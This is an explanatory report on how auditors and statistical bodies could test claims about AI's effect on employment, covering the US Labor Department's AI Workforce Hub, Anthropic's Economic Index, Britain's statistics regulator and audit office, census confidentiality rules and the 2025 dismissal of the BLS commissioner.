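| Standard deviation of unexplained changes | Workplaces needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.56 (as in Denmark) | 5,500 |
| 0.10 | 175 |
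| 0.05 | 45 |

Offices that do the same work under the same rules should vary much less than Danish workplaces in general, so the earlier example of government claims offices is more practical, but only if there are enough of them. With 20 offices in each group and a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimate of paid hours would fall below the promised 97% about one time in six even if AI had no effect. The agencies would have to include more offices, average over a longer period or make a less exact promise.

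A single company's claim is even harder to audit. No other retailer is similar enough to Walmart to show what its headcount would have been without AI. If Walmart introduced an AI system in 500 stores a year before the rest, an auditor could compare those stores with the others, but would learn nothing about jobs at head office.

The method is better suited to promises that many employers make together. A government might give AI grants to several thousand firms on condition that, as a group, they keep their paid hours within 3% of those at similar firms without grants. A statistical agency could publish the result without revealing any firm's records. But one firm could cut a third of its staff while the group kept its promise. To name that firm, an auditor would need to see its workloads, vacancies and plans for the AI system.

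## The US Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub and data from AI companies

American payroll companies have records of how many people their clients employ, and AI companies have records of which firms pay for their products. An auditor needs both for the same firms. The US Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub could bring them together, because its 41 founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several companies that run other firms' personnel systems. But the department controls the Hub, the partners volunteer their data, and the terms for sharing it are not on the Hub's website.

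### A lab with a White House mandate

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the department to lead the federal evaluation of AI's effect on the labour market. According to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), the White House asked for recurring analyses and gave supporting roles to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said in April 2026 that he wanted the Hub to become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work".

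The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page describes a research lab that will combine public and private data on jobs, skills, AI adoption and productivity. It names the partners and invites visitors to stay in touch, but it has no findings, datasets or release dates. The page calls Sonderling acting secretary, so its text predates his confirmation as secretary on 30 September.

Two of the Hub's partners, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the chipmaker NVIDIA, seem to think most of the work is still to be done. SCSP, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, ran a task force with NVIDIA on the future of work. In its final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* (December 2026), the task force complains of too little "real-time visibility" into the labour market and recommends that the government create a data partnership much like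 the one the Hub is supposed to be.

The Hub is also meant to promote AI training. Sonderling, then deputy secretary, said it would include the department's AI Literacy Framework as part of a wider effort to promote AI skills, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. An April agreement between the Department of Labor and the National Science Foundation likewise lists the Hub among the department's tools for spreading AI training. Helping employers adopt AI is reasonable work for a labour department, but it gives the Hub's staff a stake in adoption going well.

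The Hub's funding is hard to trace because the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* for its central offices gives it no budget line. The plans for the secretary's office, the policy office and the evaluation office do not mention the Hub either. The evaluation office would be a suitable place for it, because the office's written policy commits it to rigour, transparency and independence. But that office has only 17 staff and a budget of $4.3 million a year, about half what it had in 2023, and its plans for 2027 concern apprenticeships, community colleges, retirement schemes and veterans. The Hub may draw on staff elsewhere in the department.

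A strategy document is also a weak basis for long-term work, because a later administration could drop the Hub without asking Congress to repeal anything. One round of budget cuts ended the Mass Layoff Statistics programme, which had a much longer history.

### What the partners could supply

The partners' ordinary business records cover most of what an auditor would want. The table lists the records some partners are likely to hold, which may be more than they have agreed to share.

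| Partners | Records they are likely to hold | What those records leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | How people use their AI products | What happened to jobs at the user's workplace |
| UKG, Workday, Deel | Staff, pay or hours at client firms | Whether AI caused a change |
| Indeed, LinkedIn, Lightcast | Job advertisements or career profiles | Posts that employers decided not to advertise |
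| Ramp, Mastercard | Business spending, including on software | What the software did |
| Walmart, Amazon, PepsiCo | Their own workforces | What would have happened without AI |

Combining the data in the first two rows might settle whether AI had replaced workers, though no single row would be enough. If the Hub could match firms that bought AI licences in 2025 to their payroll records from 2022 to 2027, it could compare American firms the way Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces. Detecting a small effect would require data on thousands of firms. A large payroll provider might have that many clients, whereas a survey would need years to follow them.

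Two companies with useful data, ADP and Anthropic, are not founding partners of the Hub. ADP's payroll records showed that young people's employment had fallen in jobs exposed to AI. The partners include SHRM, an association of personnel managers, but no trade union or other group that mainly represents workers, although Stockton told FedScoop that unions needed to be involved. Workers can also supply useful evidence, as call-centre staff did at Commonwealth Bank to disprove the bank's claim.

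The Department of Labor says the partners have made "bold commitments" to share "data and insights". A company could keep that promise by handing over monthly records for every client, or just a few slides on customer satisfaction with AI.

Leading AI developers made a similar promise at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. They voluntarily committed to share anonymised, aggregated insights into how people use AI, so that governments could make better policy on jobs and skills. This was progress, because the release of usage data had until then depended on each company's interest in research. But "insights" is a vague term, so companies can again choose which figures to share. To check whether the developers have kept their promise, an auditor would need an agreed list of tables and a due date for each.

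Voluntary sharing can distort the average even if every figure is accurate. In a hypothetical group of 41 companies of equal size, 36 have increased their headcount by 1% and five have used AI to cut theirs by 15%. The average change is a fall of about 1%. If the five decline to share their figures, the average becomes a rise of 1%.

### Whether the Hub could embarrass its owners

A finding that AI was displacing large numbers of workers would contradict both the White House and Sonderling, and it might embarrass one of the Hub's partners. Walmart's records by type of job, for example, would show which groups of staff were shrinking while total headcount stayed flat. Oracle, another partner, has told investors that AI has already reduced its workforce, so the Hub could ask it by how much.

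There is no evidence that anyone has suppressed a result, but the arrangements give outsiders little reason for confidence. Stockton said the department was working "directly" with the White House on the launch and wanted it to be as impactful as possible. Governments announce policies this way, whereas a statistical agency like the Bureau of Labor Statistics posts a calendar of its releases, so people notice if a bad number fails to appear. If the Hub never says what it plans to publish, outsiders can't tell whether a result is missing.

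Partners have a less visible influence on the Hub because they can stop sending data. A payroll company might do so if its clients disliked a finding, and the Hub's managers would know this when wording the next one.

A published agreement could deal with much of this. Its main terms might read:

> Each partner will supply the same monthly tables for five years. The Hub will announce its release dates a year ahead and publish on those dates whatever the results. Partners may point out factual errors but may not delay or edit a release. If a partner withdraws, the Hub will name it and recalculate earlier results without its data. Approved researchers may repeat the calculations on the underlying records.

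The fourth sentence is the most useful. If employment in customer service fell by 6% with all the partners included and by 2% after one of them left, publishing both series would stop the department from presenting the departure as a recovery.

Under these terms, the Hub could not name an employer that had broken a promise, because companies would share far less data if it could. So it is suited to testing claims about industries and occupations, not forecasts by single employers such as Walmart.

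### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index, the data on Claude that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, is the best example of what an AI developer can publish on its own. Anthropic launched the series in February 2025. Software takes a sample of conversations with Claude and matches each to a task in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what people in each occupation do. Claude itself then classifies how the user and the AI divided the work. Anthropic's researchers see and publish grouped results, which protects users' privacy.

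The Index has five patterns. The examples imagine the benefits officer from earlier.

| Pattern | Example | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | She pastes in a claim and asks for a finished letter | Automation |
| Feedback loop | She hands over a spreadsheet error and reports back until Claude has fixed it | Automation |
| Task iteration | She and Claude revise a letter together | Augmentation |
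| Learning | She asks Claude to explain a rule | Augmentation |
| Validation | She writes a letter and asks Claude to check it | Augmentation |

In the Index's first edition, 57% of conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 were augmentation and 43% were automation. By August 2025, automation led by 49% to 47%, and the rest fitted neither label. Directive conversations alone had grown from 27% to 39%. In November 2025, augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. A minister could have cited the Index in support of augmentation in February, but not in September, and then again a few months later.

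These shares describe people typing to Claude in its app. Anthropic also studied businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software and found that 77% of that use in August 2025 was automation. This use is less visible but probably matters more for jobs, as the Census Bureau's results on deeper adoption also suggest.

### Why a delegated conversation is not a lost job

Researchers at OpenAI and outside economists found that by mid-2025, more than 70% of messages from ChatGPT's consumer users were unrelated to work. A person who asks for a finished wedding speech, for example, has delegated a task but probably would not have hired a speechwriter.

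At work, the label depends on what happens in the chat window. If the officer asks for a finished letter and then spends 20 minutes correcting it in another program, the Index records automation, although her manager might tick "supplement or enhance" on the Census Bureau's form. The opposite mistake is more serious. Suppose her manager dismisses two clerks and takes over their letters, revising each one with Claude. The Index records augmentation because Claude is helping the person who is typing, and the dismissed clerks do not appear in the data.

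Counting conversations also doesn't measure the amount of work involved. Suppose one officer delegates 20 short emails to Claude and saves two minutes on each, while a colleague works through a difficult appeal with Claude in one long conversation and saves three hours. Automation makes up 20 of the 21 conversations, or 95%, but augmentation accounts for 82% of the time saved. If the office later decides it can manage with fewer people, the long conversation will have contributed more to that decision. AI agents make counting even harder, because an agent may work on its own for a day after a single instruction.

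The trend can also be misleading. In the next table, which uses invented figures, people delegate 30% of their writing and 60% of their programming in both years.

| | Writing conversations | Programming conversations | Share delegated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 600 | 400 | 42% |
| Second year | 600 | 1,400 | 51% |

Nobody has changed how they work, but delegation rises by nine points because programmers have started to use the product more. The total could also change if a large employer switched to a rival's AI, which one company would see as a fall in use and the other as a rise.

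An auditor can still use the Index much like an exposure score, with the advantage that it records what people actually do. If directive use in one occupation doubles in six months, after allowing for such changes in the mix of users, that occupation's vacancies and paid hours are worth checking.

### Checking a company's account of its own product

AI companies have an interest in whether AI is found to augment or replace workers. A finding that AI mostly helps people makes regulation less likely and the product easier to sell to nervous staff. But a company may also want to persuade finance directors that its product saves labour. Nor do AI companies always try to reassure people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

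Anthropic has reduced the problem by publishing its method and releasing the grouped data behind its reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare its automation figures with payroll records that Anthropic did not control. This is a proper use of company data because someone other than the company measured the jobs.

Outsiders cannot easily check the labels because they cannot read the conversations. Small labeling errors matter. Suppose the true share of automation is 45%, and Claude mislabels 5% of those conversations as augmentation and 10% of the augmentation conversations as automation. The published share of automation would be 48%. If a few conversations fit neither label, that error is enough to hide which label is more common. A constant error would distort the trend less, but Anthropic improves its models often, and a new model may sort the same conversation differently.

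An auditor could test how Claude sorts conversations without publishing anyone's words. Trained reviewers could use a secure system to label a random sample of conversations from users who had consented, without seeing the labels Claude assigned. Repeating the test on the same sample with each new model would show how much of a change in the results came from the sorting. Anthropic would still decide which subjects to study and whether to keep publishing, which outside replication cannot change.

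### Speed and detail

The case for working with AI companies is still strong. The Census Bureau rarely asks how AI has affected tasks and jobs, whereas company logs can show within weeks that people have started giving AI a new kind of task. The logs can also cover narrow groups, such as young programmers in one state.

Logs also do not depend on a manager's memory. A software supplier's invoices show whether a business pays for AI, even if the person who fills in its survey form does not know. Public agencies currently cannot collect such records themselves, so they would have none if they refused to work with the companies.

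Each company counts in its own way, which makes the data hard to compare. OpenAI's researchers sorted messages into asking, doing and expressing, which do not match the categories used by Anthropic or the Census Bureau. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, urged legislators to set standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Without them, the Hub could end up with 41 sources that it cannot combine into a total.

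### Rival designs

The hearing was partly about the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would write the Hub into law. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it as S. 3339 on 3 December 2025 (AGORA, *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025*, 2025). John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, supports it. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the department hire AI experts, and require it to monitor how workers move between affected jobs. Employers would have to disclose AI's part in mass layoffs, but sharing data on AI adoption would be voluntary. Like the other federal bills on AI and layoffs, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

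A legal duty would make the Hub harder to close but not more independent, because the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* gives its duties to the Secretary of Labor. As a fairly modest first step, the secretary would have 45 days after the bill becomes law to ask the public for comments on collecting information. The bill also calls for benchmarks of which tasks AI could automate. These might help with planning training, but they would be another measure of exposure. Auditors already have many of those, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) has added another official set.

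Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, made less conspicuous proposals at the same hearing that would probably help an auditor more. She suggested linking firms' answers to AI surveys with data on their later hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already report.

The second change, adding occupations to wage records, would close a large gap. Suppose a company has 60 clerks and 40 engineers, and two years later it has 40 clerks and 60 engineers. A wage record without occupations shows 100 people in both years. With occupations, it shows that a third of the clerks' jobs have gone, even if the clerks left voluntarily and the company never filed a layoff notice. Unlike with the Hub, employers could not opt out. But the cost would fall on every business, including those that don't use AI, and job titles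 would need careful coding, since a company could lower its recorded number of clerks by renaming them "customer specialists".

SCSP and NVIDIA's task force proposes a partnership led by the Labor Department and run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The partnership would link data from companies, states and colleges where possible, and give researchers shared access.

| Design | Who would control it | What it would add | Main weakness |
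| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hub as it stands | The Labor Department | Private data from willing partners | No published terms |
| PREPARE Act | The Secretary of Labor | A legal duty, survey questions and layoff disclosures | Companies still choose whether to share adoption data |
| SCSP and NVIDIA's partnership | The Labor Department, with the Bureau running it | Linked records and access for researchers | Depends on companies' cooperation |
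| Palagashvili's proposals | The public agencies that hold the records | Outcomes for firms that use AI, and jobs by occupation | Slower, and more work for employers |

Putting the Bureau in charge of the data is a clear improvement on the present Hub. The Bureau has professional statisticians, routinely publishes on schedule and has experience keeping companies' data confidential, though the president's dismissal of its commissioner in 2025 showed that its independence has limits. Two of the Hub's partner companies sponsored the idea, which is a reason to ask who would write the data agreements, though not to reject the idea.

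The design may also conflict with a proposal in the Department of Labor's budget summary for 2027 to move the Bureau to the Commerce Department, alongside the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The move could make it easier to link surveys of AI use with employment records. But it would also put the statisticians in a different department from the Hub, and the Labor Secretary would lead a partnership run by an agency that no longer reported to him.

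The task force also wants the government to set measurable thresholds in advance and expand support for workers when the labour market crosses them. This comes close to a testable commitment, and it would leave ministers less room to argue about what a bad number meant after seeing it.

The choice of data would matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the government had promised extra help once young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell ten points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll records and 2 points in the government's American Community Survey. Whoever chose between these sources would therefore have decided whether workers got the extra help.

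## Britain's statistics regulator and the independence of auditors

When a British minister misuses a figure, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) or the chair of its parent body may send the minister a public letter saying so. OSR can correct a claim within weeks, but it mainly judges how people use numbers and cannot fine anyone. Public audit offices can examine the government files behind the numbers. Statistical agencies have excellent data on private employers, but the law stops them from using it against any one firm. All of these bodies need to be able to publish results the government dislikes. In August 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it reported weak job growth.

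### A regulator apart from the statisticians

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 set up the UK Statistics Authority, which sits outside any minister's department and presents its annual report to Parliament. Its two main arms are the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces figures such as the unemployment rate, and the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which checks whether ONS, government departments and other official producers follow a code of practice. The head of OSR answers to the Authority's board, not to the managers of ONS.

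Although the same board oversees OSR and ONS, OSR has not been lenient with ONS over the Labour Force Survey, Britain's main source on unemployment and on employment by occupation. In a letter to ONS, Kent-Smith, OSR's deputy head, kept the survey's results under "official statistics in development", a label used to warn users that ONS is still working on them. Anyone who used the survey to test a claim about AI and jobs would have to allow for that.

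### How a complaint becomes a letter

Anyone can complain to OSR, and its staff also look for problems themselves. They first decide whether a concern falls within their remit, and often contact the person or department that used the figure. They may then reply privately or publish a letter, which the Authority's chair sometimes signs. A public log lists every issue they consider.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026) records 167 cases in the year to March 2026. Members of the public raised about half of them and members of parliament 6%. OSR responded publicly in 19 cases and privately in 111, and made no response in 34. Three were still open in late May. OSR argues that a quiet conversation can achieve as much as a public letter. That is plausible when a press officer has made an honest mistake, but a private reply does little for people who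 have already heard the wrong figure.

The typical case took 24 days to close, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex A* (2026). Prominent cases can take longer. On 3 June 2026, the shadow defence secretary complained about a claim that the government was increasing defence spending by £270 billion. The Authority judged the claim "incorrect and misleading" about two months later, according to Markson's *Stats watchdog* (2026).

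Since October 2025, the code has included standards for every number that public bodies use in public, even in press releases and social media posts. The most useful standard for an auditor requires public bodies to make the underlying data or analysis available to everyone. That month, a newspaper quoted figures from London's City Hall on American tourists. OSR could not reproduce the figures or find the analysis behind them, and City Hall published the analysis after OSR contacted it. Under the same rule, a department that says AI has saved its staff 500,000 hours should publish the calculation.

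### Wales's 100,000 apprenticeships

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) does not seem to have published a ruling on AI and jobs. There is none among the case studies in its 2025/26 review or the ten letters up to August 2026 on its *UK Statistics Authority* page. A dispute in Wales shows how such a ruling might go, because it concerned a government's promise about work, and the promise included a number and a deadline.

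The Welsh Government promised 125,000 apprenticeships during the Welsh parliamentary term that ended in 2026, but cut the target to 100,000 in 2024. According to the regulator's *Annual review of casework 2025/26*, the governing party, Welsh Labour, posted on X in December 2025 that Wales had reached 100,000. Medr, the public body that funds apprenticeships and publishes the official figures, had put the total at 77,385 in its August release. It reported the post to OSR and, on OSR's advice, immediately published its more recent internal figures, which showed that the government had not yet met the target, and the party deleted the post.

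Two months later, on 9 February, the Welsh Government (2026) itself announced that it had achieved its target. In the Senedd on 24 February, the opposition leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, asked the First Minister, Eluned Morgan, whether she had met the target only by using a "far less rigorous measure", according to Price (2026), in *Welsh Government accused of misrepresenting apprenticeship figures*.

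Medr publishes two counts of people starting apprenticeships. The first includes everyone who starts. The second, which Medr calls more rigorous, leaves out people who withdraw in the first eight weeks or transfer out of their programme. If 1,000 people start, 80 withdraw within eight weeks and 40 transfer, the first count is 1,000 and the second is 880.

*Welsh Government accused of cherry-picking data to claim 100,000 apprenticeship target met* (2026) reports that Penny Young, the Authority's interim chair, wrote to Morgan in March that the rigorous count did not support the claim, which "could be perceived as cherry-picking the data". Julie James, a Welsh minister, replied that ministers had relied on Medr's internal figures rather than its official statistics. In a second letter in April, Young (2026) pointed out that, according to Medr's own notes, the target used the rigorous measure,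 so counting every starter appeared inconsistent with earlier reports.

The press release was still on the government's website after the May election, with the claim unchanged. OSR could not make ministers withdraw it, but journalists and opponents had an authoritative letter to quote before people voted.

Young could be so specific because Medr had published its definition before the argument began. A government that promised to help 100,000 workers with AI would face the same temptation, because it could count everyone who had ever logged in to a chatbot or only those still using it eight weeks later. If the government had not chosen a definition in advance, OSR would find it much harder to object to the larger number.

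### What the regulator leaves alone

The Authority sometimes challenges claims about cause. In an older case, ministers said a cap on welfare benefits had led more than 12,000 households to find work. The Authority accepted the count but found that the department had not shown the cap was responsible, according to *Ministers berated for massaging stats* in the left-wing newspaper Morning Star. A minister who credited AI with a rise in employment, with only the rise as evidence, would be open to the same criticism.

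The regulator also objects to misleading baselines. Before the 2024 election the government said it would raise defence spending by £75 billion. The UK Statistics Authority later told a House of Commons inquiry that the regulator had said the figure did not give the public a clear picture, because it assumed that annual spending would otherwise stay flat in cash terms. An official who claimed that AI had "saved" 10,000 jobs would need to explain how many jobs there would have been without it.

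But OSR will not comment on the method behind a number, such as the assumptions in an economic model. If the government forecast that AI would create 200,000 jobs, OSR could ask it to publish the analysis and make the uncertainty clear. It would leave economists to debate whether customers would buy enough extra goods and services to support those jobs.

Political parties can ignore OSR. In November 2025 the Conservative Party posted a chart whose cut-off axis made new housing appear to have halved under Labour. The true fall was about 6%, from 221,409 homes to 208,600. OSR contacted the party, which did not change the chart. OSR has even less power over companies, so it would have had no role in the dispute over Commonwealth Bank's voice bot.

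OSR can do very little with a claim that contains no number. When Kendall said that her government "wants AI to enhance people's jobs", OSR had no source to request and no baseline to question. A regulator that checks numbers may even encourage cautious ministers to avoid them. Someone else, usually a member of parliament or a journalist, has to get a figure from the minister before OSR can check it.

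### Auditors with access to the files

The National Audit Office (NAO) audits British departments for Parliament and investigates whether they spend money well. Its staff have a legal right to see the documents they reasonably need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work for the US Congress and can go to court if a federal agency withholds records. New York's comptroller has comparable access to state agencies. None of the three can routinely inspect a private employer's payroll, so they are best suited to checking promises about public employees.

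In July 2026, the National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* found that all 17 main British government departments expected to save money by reforming or shrinking their workforces between 2026 and 2029. Most expected some of the savings to come from AI and other digital tools. The departments' published plans did not show how they had arrived at the savings.

The NAO examined the grounds for the predictions, not how many posts AI had already made unnecessary. It had good reason to be wary. The prison and probation service had once underestimated the staff it needed to manage offenders' sentences by about 34%, or 5,400 full-time posts. The NAO also thought planners for a police recruitment drive had been optimistic in assuming that new officers would be half as effective as experienced ones in their first year and fully effective by their third.

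The government's largest claim is that digital technology and AI could produce savings and productivity gains of £45 billion a year. When a member of parliament asked why this was missing from the 2025 spending plans, a Treasury minister replied that it was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" (Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*). Because the estimate covers only potential benefits and has no date attached, it cannot yet be proved wrong.

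Smaller claims are easier to examine. In a pilot with 20,000 civil servants, tools such as Microsoft Copilot saved an average of 26 minutes per person per day, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. That is about 6% of a 7.4-hour day. If all 555,000 civil servants saved that much time, and managers could use all of it to reduce staffing, the government could do the same work with about 32,000 fewer people.

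Managers can't do that in practice. The NAO notes that employment contracts, concern for staff wellbeing and people's choices about how to use the time all limit the savings. A department can also spend the time on better service or on clearing a backlog. In 2025 the tax authority grew by 4,570 people because it hired more staff to enforce tax rules, while the Cabinet Office shrank by 1,225, and neither figure measures the effect of AI.

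An auditor could learn more from staff hours per case before and after AI, but only if the department had kept such records, and many haven't. According to WiredGov's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* (2025), an earlier NAO report found that departments often lack insight into what drives the cost of the individual activities within a service. The NAO now wants the Treasury to tell departments how to calculate workforce savings from digital technology and how to report the savings they achieve, which would give later auditors figures to test.

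The NAO is not a neutral judge of augmentation, though. Its job is to protect public money, so it counts a post that AI makes unnecessary as a saving. Its July report raised the concern that departments' estimates might be inconsistent, but called the risk that departments were missing bigger opportunities "more fundamental". If a minister promised that no civil servant would lose their job to AI, the NAO could check whether the minister had kept the promise, but might then criticise the expense.

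### Why the Census Bureau cannot name an employer

The US Census Bureau asks individual firms whether AI has reduced their employment. Title 13 of the US Code lets the Bureau use the answers only for statistics and bars it from publishing anything that identifies a firm. The Bureau therefore cannot expose a firm whose answers contradict its public statements, even though the two would be easy to compare. An employee who leaks an answer can go to prison.

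The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress re-enacted in 2018, has a similar rule for other statistical agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An agency that collects data under a promise to use them only for statistics cannot give a regulator a firm's answers to use against that firm unless the firm consents.

Regulators have tried to get around these protections. The Federal Trade Commission demanded a paper company's file copies of its census forms, and in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected only the copies held by the Census Bureau. The next year, Congress extended the protection to companies' copies.

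Firms answer honestly in part because they trust this promise. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 firms using AI have cut jobs because of it. If all of them answer honestly, the Bureau publishes an accurate figure of 5%. If the Bureau starts passing answers to a regulator, 40 of the 50 might deny the cuts. The published figure would then fall to 1%, and the regulator would identify only the ten firms that admitted cutting jobs.

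Because the Bureau keeps each firm's data confidential, readers cannot pick out a single firm's figures from a published total. Sometimes the Bureau cannot publish even the total. If one company employs nearly all the call-centre workers in a county, the county's figure would reveal the company's, so the Bureau has to withhold or blur it. People there may then learn less from official statistics about that company than about other employers, even though its cuts would hurt them most.

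This is a good argument for having an enforcer, but the enforcer does not need the survey answers. It can collect its own evidence, as California's Labor Commissioner can when investigating layoff notices, and compare it with official totals. Suppose a call-centre company cuts paid hours by 20% and blames an industry-wide slump. If the Bureau's figures show that the industry's hours fell by only 4%, the commissioner has a reason to ask for the company's records, and can do so without breaking any promise made to survey respondents.

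### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the data "rigged" without offering evidence, according to Legis1.

The Bureau routinely revises its estimates because it publishes a first figure before every employer in its survey has replied, then corrects it as late answers arrive. These revisions were unusually large, but they came to less than 0.2% of American jobs. Newsday reported in early 2026 that the July figure that preceded the dismissal had since been revised only slightly, from 73,000 to 72,000.

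McEntarfer was an economist who had spent years in government, and the Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 (Fortune, 2025). Career staff compile the jobs figures, and the commissioner normally sees them only when they are final, which makes it hard for any commissioner to rig a number. These safeguards did not protect her job, because the law gives commissioners a four-year term but allows the president to remove them sooner. Federal rules require departments to let their statistical agencies work without interference, but they do not limit the president's power to remove a commissioner. The heads of the public audit offices are much better protected from removal.

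| Body | Term of its head | Who can remove the head early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Audit Office | Ten years | The monarch, if both Houses of Parliament ask |
| GAO | 15 years | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on limited grounds |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Four years | The president |

The AI Workforce Hub has less protection still, since no statute requires it to exist.

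The Bureau then went a year without a confirmed leader. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, the chief economist of the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the Bureau's data, but the White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025 after criticism of his qualifications. Trump then nominated Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the Bureau in 2015. Matsumoto told senators in June 2026 that he did not believe anyone had rigged the data, contradicting Trump, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. The committee approved him 12 to 11, along party lines.

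The full Senate confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026). Senators voted on dozens of nominees at once, so we can infer little about him from that margin. But the committee vote suggests that the post has become more partisan since McEntarfer's confirmation.

Matsumoto also took over a smaller agency. HR Brew (2026) reported that the Bureau's funding fell by more than 22% between 2010 and 2025 and that it had recently lost nearly a quarter of its staff. Most of that fall in funding came before the dismissal. To save money, the Bureau stopped publishing monthly state figures on job openings and turnover and now releases them once a year. An auditor could have used the monthly series to see whether hiring was slowing in states where employers reported few AI layoffs.

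Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department chief economist who now runs the Economic Policy Institute, thinks lost trust and money could do more lasting harm than tampering, because whistleblowers would expose anyone who altered the figures (Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*). There is no evidence that anyone has altered them. Under Matsumoto, the Bureau has still published bad news, including the unexpected fall in jobs in November 2026 that Scripps News reported.

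People may find good news from the Bureau harder to believe. If it reported that few Americans had lost their jobs to AI, the administration's critics could point out that the president had fired the last commissioner over a weak jobs report. The firing would make even a correct finding less persuasive.
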